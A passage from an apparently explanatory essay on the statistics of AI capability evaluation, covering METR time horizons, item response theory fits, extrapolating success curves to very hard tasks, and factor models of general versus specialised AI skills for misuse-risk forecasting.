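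The estimates also depend on which tasks are in the suite. When METR switched to the larger one, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although the systems hadn't changed. Most of the new estimates were still inside the old intervals. METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Anyone who adds hard items to a test faces this problem, since there is no natural population of hard tasks to sample from.

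A long task is useful for this purpose only if someone knows how long it takes a human. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks, down from 6 of the original 14. For tasks without reliable measurements, METR uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks. According to *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), the published intervals are calculated as if all these times were exact, and including the uncertainty widens them by 14%.

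Measuring the times properly is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost over a million dollars, excluding the cost of writing the tasks. Specialists who could attempt the staff's expert step are presumably rarer than software engineers, so each task could cost even more.

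In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In November, Kinniment and colleagues published an update that included longer tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR estimates that the added tasks would take people far longer than those in the original suite. The top of the scale therefore now depends partly on estimates of how long a task would take, and such estimates have their own problems.

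METR also added more open-ended work, including a task in which AI systems designed new evaluations for METR's researchers to score. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of the evaluations useful.

### The hardest tasks in CWE-bench

Benchmark builders can still make tasks that the best systems fail. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) published *CWE-bench*, a set of 250 defensive cybersecurity tasks. They planted weaknesses in real open-source software and asked AI systems to find and repair them, without telling the systems what was wrong or where to look. A repair counted only if it blocked the researchers' attacks and left the software working. Each of eleven systems attempted every task four times. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded in 67% of its attempts and solved 79% of the tasks at least once.

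The researchers then fitted a Rasch model and estimated that 66 of the 250 tasks had a difficulty above the strongest system's ability, meaning it would fail each of them more often than not. When they refitted the model to 300 resamples of the results, the 95% interval for this number was 48 to 78. So even in a new benchmark with thousands of recorded attempts, the share of tasks too hard for the best system could plausibly be anywhere from about a fifth to nearly a third.

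That is still a much better supply of hard items than METR had for Opus 4.6, but most of the 66 tasks are only moderately hard. The benchmark has 20 tasks that no system solved. These have no finite best-fitting difficulty in a Rasch model, so any position they have on the scale must come from the fitting procedure.

The systems are also close in ability. On a task of median difficulty, the model predicts a success rate of 77% for the top four systems and 42% for the bottom five, a gap of about 1.5 logits. On a task four logits above the average ability of the top four, each of those four would have about a 2% chance of success per attempt, the same as on the hardest step in the invented pathway. If the Rasch model were right and attempts were independent, there would be about a two-in-three chance that all 44 attempts failed, which is the same result an impossible task would produce.

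Forty-four attempts also provide less information than 44 independent ones would. GPT-6 Astra had mixed results on only 44 of the 250 tasks. On the others it either passed all four attempts or failed all four, so the later attempts usually repeated the first result. Other systems can also solve tasks whose difficulty is above the strongest system's ability. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 solved 198 tasks at least once, while the three leading systems together solved 226. These results are a poor fit for a Rasch model, in which the strongest system has the best chance on every task.

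Some of the failures may not reflect a lack of ability. The researchers limited each attempt to an hour and counted it as a failure if a safety filter blocked the request. Those rules make sense for a benchmark of usefulness but could be misleading for a judgment about misuse, because a malicious user might get around the filter or have more than an hour.

### Too few capable systems

An item's difficulty is also an estimate, and its precision follows the same formula, except that the information comes from the systems that attempted the item. Each attempt contributes a²P(1 − P). If 44 independent attempts at an item with a discrimination of 1 succeed half the time, the standard error of its difficulty is about 0.3. If only one of the 44 succeeds, the standard error is about 1. Adding weak systems hardly helps, because they almost certainly fail. A precise estimate requires systems with a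 real chance of success, and for the hardest items there may be only two or three of these in the world, or none.

A human exam may have thousands of test-takers and a hundred questions, while AI benchmarks often have thousands of questions and far fewer test-takers. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, studied how this affects estimates of ability and difficulty. They used simulation because the true values are unknown in real data, so the estimates can't be checked. They took realistic item properties and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, simulated results under three common item-response models, and tried to recover the true values with four estimation methods, covering 18,000 combinations of conditions in all.

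Two of the four methods are long established. Marginal maximum likelihood averages over the possible abilities of each system when it fits the items, and Markov chain Monte Carlo draws many plausible sets of values. The other two were variational inference, which computes a simpler approximation of the answer, and a neural network. Jiang and colleagues found that classical methods can become too slow to use on large benchmarks. Methods that do scale can give unreliable rankings and estimates of item properties when there are few systems, or when abilities don't follow a bell curve. The abilities of AI systems often don't, since they can be skewed or clustered. For example, a few frontier systems may be well ahead of many weaker ones, which is also when someone would most want to know about a very hard step.

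Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied 192 systems, an unusually large group that ranged from small open-weight systems to the main commercial ones. Their benchmarks test behaviour, such as whether a system refuses harmful requests, so "success" means a safe answer and the findings don't show what the systems can do, but the statistical lesson still applies. They split the systems randomly into two halves, fitted the two-parameter model to each half separately, and picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half. In the second half, those items kept on average only 28% of their discrimination on the AdvBench benchmark and 38% on HarmBench.

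This is partly a selection effect, since the highest of several hundred noisy estimates are usually the ones most inflated by chance. It also happens because, if every system above a certain ability passes an item and every system below it fails, a steeper curve always fits better and the estimated discrimination grows without limit. Hard items are especially prone to this because an item that only the strongest system solves divides the group perfectly.

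A noisy estimate of an item's discrimination can make a difficult step look almost impossible for a weaker system that would sometimes complete it. If the fitted discrimination is 3 and the system's ability is two units below the item's difficulty, the curve gives the system a 0.25% chance of success. If the true discrimination is only 28% as large, or 0.84, the chance is 16%.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues got better results by regularising the fit with priors that pull extreme values towards typical ones. The share of discrimination that survived rose to 68% and 76%, and most of the other estimates barely changed. They recommend this as standard practice for groups of this size. That seems right for an item bank as a whole, but the priors make every item look more like an average item unless there is strong evidence otherwise. There is little such evidence for an item that only one or two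 systems have solved.

A simpler model avoids the problem by giving all items the same discrimination. The CWE-bench researchers used this approach, and with eleven systems they had little alternative. But Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this simplification on eight benchmarks and rejected it on all of them, finding that the fitted discriminations varied about tenfold within each one. Evaluators with few systems therefore have to choose between a model that is probably wrong and one they can't estimate well.

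*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) concludes that just 12 systems are enough for stable difficulty estimates, if evaluators choose them well. Its method ranks the available systems by overall capability, divides the ranking into roughly equal intervals and takes one system from each, plus a few extra from the top and bottom. This is good advice, since systems with a wide range of abilities reveal more than the same number with nearly equal ability. But evaluators can only choose from systems that exist, so the method can't make up for a lack of highly capable ones. A stable estimate can also be wrong, because if all 12 systems fail an item, the same prior will give about the same difficulty each time, whether or not it is accurate.

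The largest groups of systems don't solve the problem either. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a project called metabench, which fitted item-response models to more than 5,000 records of language models' results on six benchmarks. Datasets that large are possible because the tests cost little to run and many people publish small systems. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) used about a hundred open-weight systems, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters, for each of two multilingual benchmarks. That is a respectable sample for items of ordinary difficulty, but systems this small would probably all fail a step that defeats most specialists.

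### What adaptive testing can fix

Adaptive testing saves effort by skipping items that are far too easy or far too hard for the system being tested. In *AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans*, Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue that AI evaluation in general should move from fixed test sets to adaptive testing. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that roughly ten adaptively chosen items were enough to recover the full scores on several benchmarks, which cut the cost of testing by 97% to 99%.

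The savings depend on having suitable items to choose from. The next table shows how many items it takes to measure a system with an ability of 6 with a standard error of 0.5, if every item has a discrimination of 1.

| Difficulty of the available items | Items needed |
|---|---|
| 6 | 16 |
| 3 | 89 |
| 0 | 1,622 |

If the item bank has plenty of items at difficulty 6, an adaptive test will select them, and the evaluator needs only 16. If the hardest items have a difficulty of 3, the test will select those, which is still far better than choosing at random. But the evaluator then needs at least 89 of them, and the bank may not have that many. If the system passes every item, the estimate rises until the items run out, and its final value depends mostly on the prior.

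The published savings don't show how adaptive tests perform in this situation. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues checked their short tests on systems left out of the fitting, but they chose those systems at random, a quarter of the group each time, so most were probably well within the range of the others. A new frontier system may be stronger than every system used to calibrate the test.

Adaptive testing can also worsen the shortage of data on hard items. It gives very hard items only to systems that might pass them, so few systems attempt those items, and their difficulty and discrimination stay uncertain. Choosing items this way makes sense for measuring ability, but the safety staff already know the system's ability fairly well. They need to learn about the step, which they know almost nothing about. An adaptive test might let them skip several thousand ordinary questions, and they could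 spend the money saved on writing tasks that resemble the step and running the strongest available systems on them many times.

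## What happens when the fitted curve is extended beyond the data

Until the safety staff have tasks that resemble the expert step, they may extend the curve they already have. They would guess how far the step lies above the system's ability and read off the chance of success at that distance. Using a fitted curve outside its calibrated range risks extrapolation error, even if the curve fits well inside that range.

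The staff need to extend the curve to estimate how today's system would do on a task harder than any it has tried, and they would also like to predict how next year's system will do. The estimate for the harder task depends on the far end of the curve, because difficulty rises while ability stays fixed. The prediction for next year's system also depends on how fast ability grows.

### Curves that agree in the middle

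The logistic curve is only one of many S-shaped curves. Psychometricians also use a curve based on the normal distribution, the familiar bell shape:

P = Φ(x / 1.702)

Here x = a(θ − b) is the gap between ability and difficulty in logits, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The constant 1.702 stretches the normal curve to match the logistic one, so that they always differ by less than one percentage point.

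| Gap x | Logistic curve | Normal curve | Logistic ÷ normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| −2 | 11.9% | 12.0% | 1 |
| −4 | 1.8% | 0.94% | 1.9 |
| −6 | 0.25% | 0.02% | 12 |
| −8 | 0.034% | 0.00013% | 260 |

Far below even odds, the estimated chance of success on the logistic curve falls by a factor of about 2.7 with each further logit. On the normal curve, the factor keeps growing, from about 3 between two and three logits below even odds to about 11 between six and seven. If the expert step is six logits below even odds, switching from the logistic to the normal curve divides the estimate for the whole misuse pathway by 12.

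Ordinary test results are unlikely to show which curve is right. The gap between the curves is almost at its widest near a success rate of 72%, but detecting it there would take about 9,000 attempts at items whose difficulty the evaluator already knew exactly. Near a success rate of 3%, it would still take about 1,400 such attempts. In practice, evaluators estimate difficulty and discrimination from the same results, and small adjustments to those estimates can hide most of the gap.

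Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the same point about the Epoch Capabilities Index. Other S-shaped curves can fit benchmark scores as well as the logistic one, and the choice of curve determines how far apart two systems appear. This is a minor problem for most purposes. Lewis found that replacing the index values with simple ranks changes little, since the two have a correlation of about 0.97. *Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025), which describes a model that uses the length of a system's written reasoning as well as its accuracy, reports more generally that fitting the wrong curve typically rescales the estimates but keeps their order. That is enough for a leaderboard, but the safety staff need a probability, which a wrong curve makes unreliable.

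Some curves have much fatter tails. The Cauchy curve, matched to the logistic's steepness where the chance of success is 50%, gives a 6.7% chance when ability is six logits below difficulty, 27 times the logistic figure. Evaluators could rule out the Cauchy curve more easily, because at two logits below it already gives 18%, compared with the logistic's 12%.

### Guessing floors and slips

If L is the logistic probability of success, a guessing floor c raises it to P = c + (1 − c)L, and a slip rate s lowers it to P = (1 − s)L.

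A floor of 1% raises a 50% chance of success only to 50.5%. Six logits lower, it raises the chance from 0.25% to 1.2%, and beyond that point the floor accounts for nearly all of the prediction. So the staff would need to know whether the expert step has a floor. A multiple-choice exam has one because people can guess from a list of options. A step that requires someone to produce a working result has no such list, although a lucky attempt may still succeed now and then.

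Leaving out a floor that does exist leads an analyst to overestimate a weak system. A system whose ability is four logits below the difficulty of a four-option question answers it correctly about 26% of the time, mostly by guessing. An analyst who fitted a curve without a floor would conclude that the system was only one logit below. The analyst would then predict 26% success on an open-ended version of the same problem, when the true chance was 1.8%.

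Ignoring slips, or careless failures on easy tasks, when fitting the curve can raise the estimated chance of success on very hard tasks. A failure on a task where the curve gave a 99.9% chance of success counts about ten times as heavily against the fit as a failure at even odds. A few slips on very easy tasks can therefore flatten the fitted curve, which raises the estimates for very hard tasks. The direct effect of slips on those estimates is small. A 1% slip rate lowers a 0.25% chance of success to 0.2475%.

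In a study of its modelling choices published in March 2026, METR showed how strong this effect can be. It altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that the system passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the change only improved the record, the 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. With no failures on those short tasks, the fitted curve was steeper, and the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours.

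The two fits disagree much more about long tasks. The horizons imply slopes of about 0.6 for the real record and a little over 0.9 for the altered one. On a task that takes a person 1,000 hours, the first curve gives about a 7% chance of success and the second about 1%. Whether the system sometimes fails a five-minute task should barely affect this estimate.

METR tried capping the chance of success at 99.5%, loosely based on research in which people failed trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. Lewis offers another explanation for the odd result. METR's shortest tasks are mostly single actions, while the longer ones require many actions in a row. If long tasks follow the chain model, small differences in reliability at each action become large differences in overall success, so long tasks separate strong systems from weak ones more sharply than short tasks do. A single fitted slope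 then falls between the slopes that would suit each group. If Lewis is right, a cap wouldn't be enough, and the curve would need different slopes for short and long tasks.

### Tasks that look alike but differ in difficulty

So far, we have assumed that the staff know how hard the step is. Suppose instead that they know only what kind of task it is, and that the difficulty of such tasks is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 logits. A task of typical difficulty is 6 logits above the system's ability, so the system has a 0.25% chance of solving it. The average chance across all such tasks is about 1.4%, nearly six times as high.

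The unusually easy tasks account for the difference. A task four logits easier than usual gives the system a 12% chance of success, an increase of nearly 12 percentage points, while a task four logits harder lowers the chance by at most 0.25 points. The easiest sixth of the tasks contribute about 80% of the expected successes.

The asymmetry reverses at high success rates. If the typical chance of success is 99.75%, the same variation lowers the average to 98.6%, and if it is 80%, the average falls to about 70%. This happens because an unusually hard task can lower the chance of success more than an unusually easy one can raise it. Ignoring the variation therefore overestimates a system's success on tasks it usually passes and underestimates it on tasks it usually fails.

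For a single attempt at an unfamiliar step, the average of 1.4% is the better estimate, since the staff don't know whether the step is one of the easy ones. But they can't treat each retry as an independent 1.4% chance. If they did, they would estimate a 51% chance of at least one success in fifty attempts. The chance is only about 25% if the step's difficulty is unknown but the same on every attempt, and the attempts are otherwise independent.

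Uncertainty about a step's discrimination has a similar effect. Discrimination varied about tenfold within each benchmark that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied. If a step's difficulty is six units above the system's ability and its discrimination is 1, the chance of success is 0.25%. If its discrimination is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, the average chance is 2.4%, almost all of it from the flatter curve at 0.5.

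### Difficulty and human time

METR's original curve treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption in their re-analysis of METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. In their fullest model, a task's difficulty has three parts: one that depends on how long the task takes humans, one shared by a family of similar tasks, and one specific to the task. All the systems share one slope, as in a Rasch model.

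The part that depends on human time follows a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces. The researchers required it never to fall as tasks get longer, but otherwise let the data determine its shape. All 26 systems share one spline. METR had earlier tried a separate spline for each system and found no improvement. Nguyen and Fithian think this was probably because METR didn't pool the data. The shared spline produced the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes described in section 1. For six systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the new curve changed the estimates substantially, in some cases moving them outside METR's 95% intervals.

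To check whether the extra flexibility helped, the researchers divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each model to four of them and predicted results on the fifth. They scored the predictions in four ways and weighted the tasks in three ways, which gave 12 comparisons. In all 12, both the full model and a simpler one with only the spline had better average scores than the common-slope logistic curve, the best option in METR's earlier tests.

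Much of that gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, the old and new curves nearly coincide, so the comparison gives little reason to prefer either when predicting how a frontier system will perform on a very hard task.

Repeated attempts at the same task were much less independent than the standard model assumes. If attempts were independent at the fitted success rates, systems would have passed every time or failed every time in about 60% of the sets of repeated runs. They did so in 83%. Nguyen and Fithian account for this by letting the success rate for each pairing of a system and a task vary around the curve's prediction, which gives less weight to repeated runs. For the staff, this means that eight failures on one task are weaker evidence about similar tasks than one failure on each of eight different tasks.

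The full model also averages over unseen difficulty, as in the 1.4% example. It predicts success on a new task of a given length by combining the variation between families with the variation within them. This is correct for a randomly chosen software task, but the staff would have to assume that the expert step belongs to the same population to apply it there.

After rescaling, the full model's ability estimates almost exactly match METR's published horizons, with an R² of 0.996, more closely than the model's own horizons do. The estimates of which systems are better, and by how much on the model's scale, are therefore fairly robust, but the conversion of those abilities into hours of human work depends on the shape of the spline.

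How difficulty rises with task length is unknown beyond the longest tasks in the data, which take up to 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the roughly straight line may not continue, and that checks on a straight-line model wouldn't reveal a bend. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of success on a 30-hour task, and the straight line adds 2.3 logits of difficulty for a tenfold increase in length. Its chance on a 300-hour task is then 9%. If difficulty stops rising at 30 hours, the chance stays at 50%, and if difficulty rises twice as steeply from there, it falls to 1%. Results on tasks shorter than 30 hours fit all three cases equally well. METR's longer tasks from November 2026 could help reveal a bend, but errors in their estimated human times would make it harder to see.

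### The dispute over 80% horizons

Another re-analysis led to a public disagreement about how much it matters that tasks vary in difficulty. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted a Bayesian item-response model that lets tasks of equal length differ in both difficulty and discrimination. The model combines prior assumptions with the data to give a range of plausible values for each quantity.

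Moss compared two meanings of an 80% time horizon. A "typical" horizon is the task length at which a system has an 80% chance of solving a task of average difficulty for its length. A "marginal" horizon is the length at which it solves 80% of all tasks on average, including unusually hard ones. The two are the same at 50%, but at 80% the marginal horizon was roughly a tenth as long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimated a typical horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of about 50 seconds, while METR had reported 15 minutes. Moss concluded that METR's 80% horizons overstate what systems can do by about a factor of ten.

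Kwa of METR replied that METR's figures are closer to the marginal horizon than to the typical one. METR fits its curve to the results of all tasks at each length, so variation among tasks of the same length has already flattened the curve. Moss then withdrew the claim that METR computes the typical horizon, but still doubted that its method gives the marginal one.

METR's reply is largely right about the middle of the curve, but a flatter curve can account for the variation where there are data and still be wrong in the tail. In the earlier example with a standard deviation of 2 logits, a logistic curve with a slope of about 0.62 follows the true average closely near even odds. Six logits below that point, it gives 2.3%, while the true average is 1.4%.

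Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built a similar Bayesian model and agreed with Moss that the marginal horizon is the one to use. But Barry's 80% horizons for recent systems were about twice as long as METR's, while Moss's were ten times shorter. Barry suspected that they disagreed because some tasks have only estimated human times. Moss treated every recorded time as exact, which makes errors in those times look like variation in difficulty. Barry estimated the variation using only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions.

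This makes Moss's order-of-magnitude figure doubtful, though the distinction behind it is sound. It also makes it hard for the safety staff to choose how much variation in difficulty to assume. Assuming more variation lowers the predicted success rate on tasks a system usually passes and raises it on tasks it usually fails. If Moss's estimate of the variation is too large, a forecast that uses it will understate the system's reliability at routine work and overstate its chance at the expert step.

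### METR's study of its own choices

In its March study, METR tried about a dozen ways of turning task length into a chance of success, including a common slope for all systems, the 99.5% cap, the Cauchy curve, a curve borrowed from survival analysis and several methods that assume no particular shape. For Claude Opus 4.6, reasonable alternatives changed the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. The horizons of other systems usually changed less. Most alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems, but the results generally stayed within METR's existing intervals.

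Those intervals are very wide for the newest systems, so even a large change can stay inside them. Some of the changes were still noticeable. METR had just corrected a mistake in its fitting program, a penalty on steep slopes that made every curve slightly too flat. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%.

METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. When it removed the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to just over 7. Nearly all of the drop came from a few machine-learning research tasks on which the model did especially well. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thought the scores were genuine.

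Errors in human times also matter. METR found that 80% of expert estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. The longest recorded times are likely to be overestimates, because overestimating a task's time makes it more likely to rank among the longest. To estimate the effect of correcting for this, METR added noise to the times, measured how the horizons changed and projected the trend back to zero noise. This suggested that removing the noise could lower the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%. METR stressed how uncertain the correction was, and it is itself an extrapolation.

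Earlier critics worried more about the shape of the curve. According to *How to game the METR plot* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved roughly 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours and none of those lasting two to four hours. A logistic curve can't drop that abruptly, so the fitted curve underestimated success on the shorter tasks. There were only six longer tasks, most of them security contests, so the drop may reflect the tasks' subject more than their length.

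In the discussion that followed, one commenter estimated horizons with a method that uses only tasks of nearby lengths. The overall trend was similar, but the intervals were wider. The logistic curve gives narrower intervals because it also uses results from much shorter or longer tasks. This reduces the data needed if the curve has the right shape, but makes the estimate look more certain than it is if the shape is wrong.

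METR's conclusion that the choice of curve matters less than the choice of tasks applies to 50% and 80% horizons, which lie within the data or near its edge. It doesn't extend to a success rate of 1%. METR notes that the data barely constrained the curve at that end because it lacked longer tasks.

### Predicting next year's system

The logistic and normal curves give success probabilities that differ twelvefold at six logits below even odds, but they agree again once a stronger system's ability matches the task's difficulty. Estimating when a system will have an even chance at the expert step therefore requires the step's difficulty and a forecast of how ability will grow, but not the shape of the tail.

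Moss could not determine from METR's data how ability will grow, because four different curves for ability over time fitted past results about equally well. The straight line corresponds to steady exponential growth in time horizons, the quadratic and power-law curves accelerated when fitted to the data, and the fourth curve levels off. For each curve, the table gives the average predicted dates at which the 50% time horizon reaches two distant marks, measured in human working time.

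| Growth of ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

The accelerating and straight-line forecasts differ by at most ten months on when the one-month mark will be reached, and by up to two and a half years on the 125-year mark. Kwa suggested that results going back to GPT-2 in 2019 would rule out some of the curve shapes. Moss added METR's published results for earlier systems, and the four shapes still fitted about equally well.

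The recent growth rate is better established than the future shape of the curve. Moss's straight-line model gives a doubling time of 4.3 months, close to METR's own figure. ErnestScribbler re-estimated the trend by treating human task times in different ways, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% each time. But counting failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would leave the growth rate unchanged only if it were the same for short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people on harder tasks, which could also bias the doubling time.

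An error in today's horizon therefore affects the two forecasts differently. With a slope of 1, overstating the horizon by a factor of 2.3 more than doubles the estimated chance of success on a very hard task. The same error moves the predicted date for any milestone by about five months if the horizon doubles every 4.3 months.

The staff may not want to wait for even odds, since a 1% chance of success at the step could already worry them. The shape of the curve's tail then matters again, though it affects the date less than the probability. With the same slope and doubling time, the logistic curve puts the 1% mark about 29 months before the system reaches even odds, and the normal curve puts it about 25 months before. If the step's difficulty is uncertain by a standard deviation of 2 logits, the average chance of success passes 1% about 40 months before a system has even odds on a typical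 task of that kind. All these dates assume steady growth.

Even forecasts less than a year ahead can be badly wrong. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with only a 20% chance of exceeding 40 hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she adjusted upwards because growth might have sped up. By early March, after METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, she considered her forecast much too conservative. She had misjudged the pace of progress, and a better curve for very hard tasks wouldn't have prevented that.

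## Why general ability may not predict a specialised skill

Even a perfect forecast of general ability would give the safety staff only one number for each system. The expert step requires a skill that people spend years acquiring, and two systems with the same general ability could differ considerably in that skill. In a factor model, this difference belongs to the specific part of the score.

### What a correlation of 0.9 leaves open

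For a specialised skill, the factor equation reads

skill = loading × general ability + specific part

Suppose the staff measure skill at the expert step in logits, and that it varies between systems with a standard deviation of 2 logits. If its correlation with general ability is 0.9, general ability accounts for 0.9², or 81%, of the variance. The specific part accounts for the other 19%. Variance is a squared quantity, so the standard deviation of the specific part is much more than 19% of the total:

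2 × √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.87 logits

If the specific parts follow a bell curve, 95% of systems lie within 1.7 logits of the value that general ability predicts. For a predicted 5% chance of success, that range is about 1% to 23%. The calculation already assumes that the staff know general ability exactly, so adding ordinary items wouldn't narrow the range.

| Correlation with general ability | Variance left over | 95% range around a 5% prediction |
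|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 51% | 0.3% to 46% |
| 0.8 | 36% | 0.5% to 36% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 0.9% to 23% |
| 0.95 | 10% | 1.5% to 15% |
| 0.99 | 2% | 2.9% to 8.4% |

At the top of the range for 0.9, the whole misuse pathway would be about 4.5 times as likely to succeed as the staff estimated. A malicious user who can choose between systems would also tend to pick one that is better at the step than its general ability suggests. If thirteen systems each had a predicted 5% chance of success and their specific parts were independent, the best would typically have a chance of about 18%.

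The correlation depends on how much the systems vary in general ability, even if the prediction error stays the same. Among the leading systems of a single season, general ability might vary only a quarter as much as in the example. The correlation would then fall from 0.9 to 0.46, though the predictions would be just as accurate. A high correlation in a group that includes very weak systems shows mainly that strong systems beat weak ones, which the staff already knew. They would learn more from the prediction error in logits.

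### Why the item bank hides the specific part

If only one item in the bank needs the skill, a single result on it can't separate skill from luck. Across many systems, the specific part of the skill only makes results on that item look slightly more random. In the example, an item with a true discrimination of 1 would appear to have a discrimination of about 0.89, and the difference would be well within the margin of error.

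Running the item several times removes some of the luck, although Nguyen and Fithian found that repeat runs mostly agree. A system that passes every time may have the skill, or it may just happen to know the answer to that one item.

With two such items, evaluators can check whether the same systems do unexpectedly well on both, but the correlation is weak. If systems have a 50% chance of solving each item and general ability is held fixed, a specific part of 0.87 logits produces a correlation of only about 0.14 between the results. Evaluators would need about 200 systems for that correlation to exceed two standard errors, and more for items that systems rarely solve.

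A large bank of items on other subjects doesn't help. Suppose a system has a 50% chance on each of 990 ordinary items, and its general ability predicts a 5% chance on each of ten items that need the specialised skill. If its skill is really two logits better than predicted, its true chance on each of those ten is 28%, so it will probably solve two or three of them instead of one or none. Those extra successes raise its ability estimate by only about 0.01 logits, so the predicted chance on the next item of that kind stays at about 5%.

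A psychometric model with several abilities could include a separate one for the specialised skill. But fitting the model picks out the abilities that explain the most results, so any second or third ability will probably reflect a subject with many items. If only ten items in a thousand test the skill, they are unlikely to produce a separate ability.

### How many abilities researchers have found

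Early factor studies of AI systems found different numbers of abilities. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) reports that Burnell and colleagues identified three abilities in 2023 from only 29 systems, and that the largest of the three explained 33% of the shared variance. A year later, Ilić and Gignac settled on a model with two abilities, one of which affected every test.

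Newer datasets point more clearly to one dominant ability. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that explains 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 systems on 10 benchmarks. All ten benchmarks had loadings above 0.76, but a loading of 0.76 still leaves 42% of a benchmark's variance unexplained by the factor. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) compares 96 versions of leading systems on 12 benchmarks. The average correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.79, and the standard test for the number of factors again indicated one. Both studies took their scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, so they aren't independent confirmations.

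Some of this shared ability is progress over time. Zhu found that release date explained about half of the variation in the main factor. Two skills that both improve every year will be correlated even if developers improve them by unrelated means. For example, if two benchmarks each correlate 0.71 with release date and 0.79 with each other, their correlation among systems released on the same day would be 0.58. When Zhu fitted three factors and then removed the time trend, the main factor's share of the shared variance fell from 75% to 60%, but with so few systems, the interval for that drop included zero.

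Zhu also predicted a system's score on one benchmark from its scores on the other eleven, which is close to what the staff want to do. For four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work, a simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation. Three factors explained 81%, but this advantage disappeared with some prediction methods. The typical error of the simple average was 0.47 standard deviations. If the same error applied to a skill with a standard deviation of 2 logits, a 5% prediction would have a range of about 0.8% to 25%, nearly the same as in the invented example. The staff's task is harder, because Zhu's eleven predictors included the other professional benchmarks.

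Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, had far more data: individual answers from over 4,000 publicly submitted systems on six benchmarks. They compared six possible structures and preferred a bifactor model, which has one general ability and a separate one for each benchmark, seven in all. Its curve adds a term to the two-parameter one:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₀g + a₁s − b)))

Here g is general ability, s is the ability specific to the item's benchmark, and a₀ and a₁ are the item's discriminations for g and s. The constant b makes the item harder or easier.

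The researchers compared the structures by predicting answers they had held back. Given one success and one failure, the bifactor model assigned the success a higher probability about 95% of the time. A model with only general ability did so 90% of the time, so general ability alone predicts well. But a model with six unrelated abilities and no general one also reached 95%. General ability apparently adds little once evaluators have a system's answers to similar questions. The staff have no such answers for the expert step, so they can't estimate s and have to rely on g.

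Hardy and colleagues also divided the variation in benchmark scores by source instead of by ability. Differences between benchmarks, mostly in difficulty, accounted for 43% of it. Differences between submitters accounted for about 9%, twice as much as differences in system architecture. The researchers think the submitter differences reflect unrecorded choices about training data and methods, which are also a likely source of specialised skills. They caution that bifactor models of human test results tend to exaggerate the general ability, and that nobody has checked whether they also do so for AI systems.

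*BenchMIRT*, which the research institute Ai2 published in September 2026, also works with individual questions. Ai2 fitted a model to the results of 100 systems on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, without specifying what each benchmark was meant to measure. Two main abilities emerged, general reasoning and safety, and repeated analyses gave the same two. Ten of the benchmarks came from a safety suite, which probably explains why the second ability was safety. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, who used only safety benchmarks, found three separate safety abilities.

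The number of abilities these studies find therefore depends on which tests the researchers included. None of the studies had enough items on any one narrow laboratory or cyber skill for it to show up as a separate ability. Their results show that general ability explains much of the variation in broad benchmark scores, but they can't show that it explains all but a small part of the variation in a specialised skill.

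### The case for relying on general ability

Hazardous knowledge has nevertheless followed general ability closely. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, studied this with WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. They calculated a general capability score for 26 chat systems from 12 ordinary benchmarks and compared it with the systems' results on WMDP. The rank correlations with hazardous knowledge were 0.88 for biology, 0.81 for chemistry and 0.86 for cybersecurity. (The published figures are negative, because the researchers counted hazardous knowledge as a lower safety score.)

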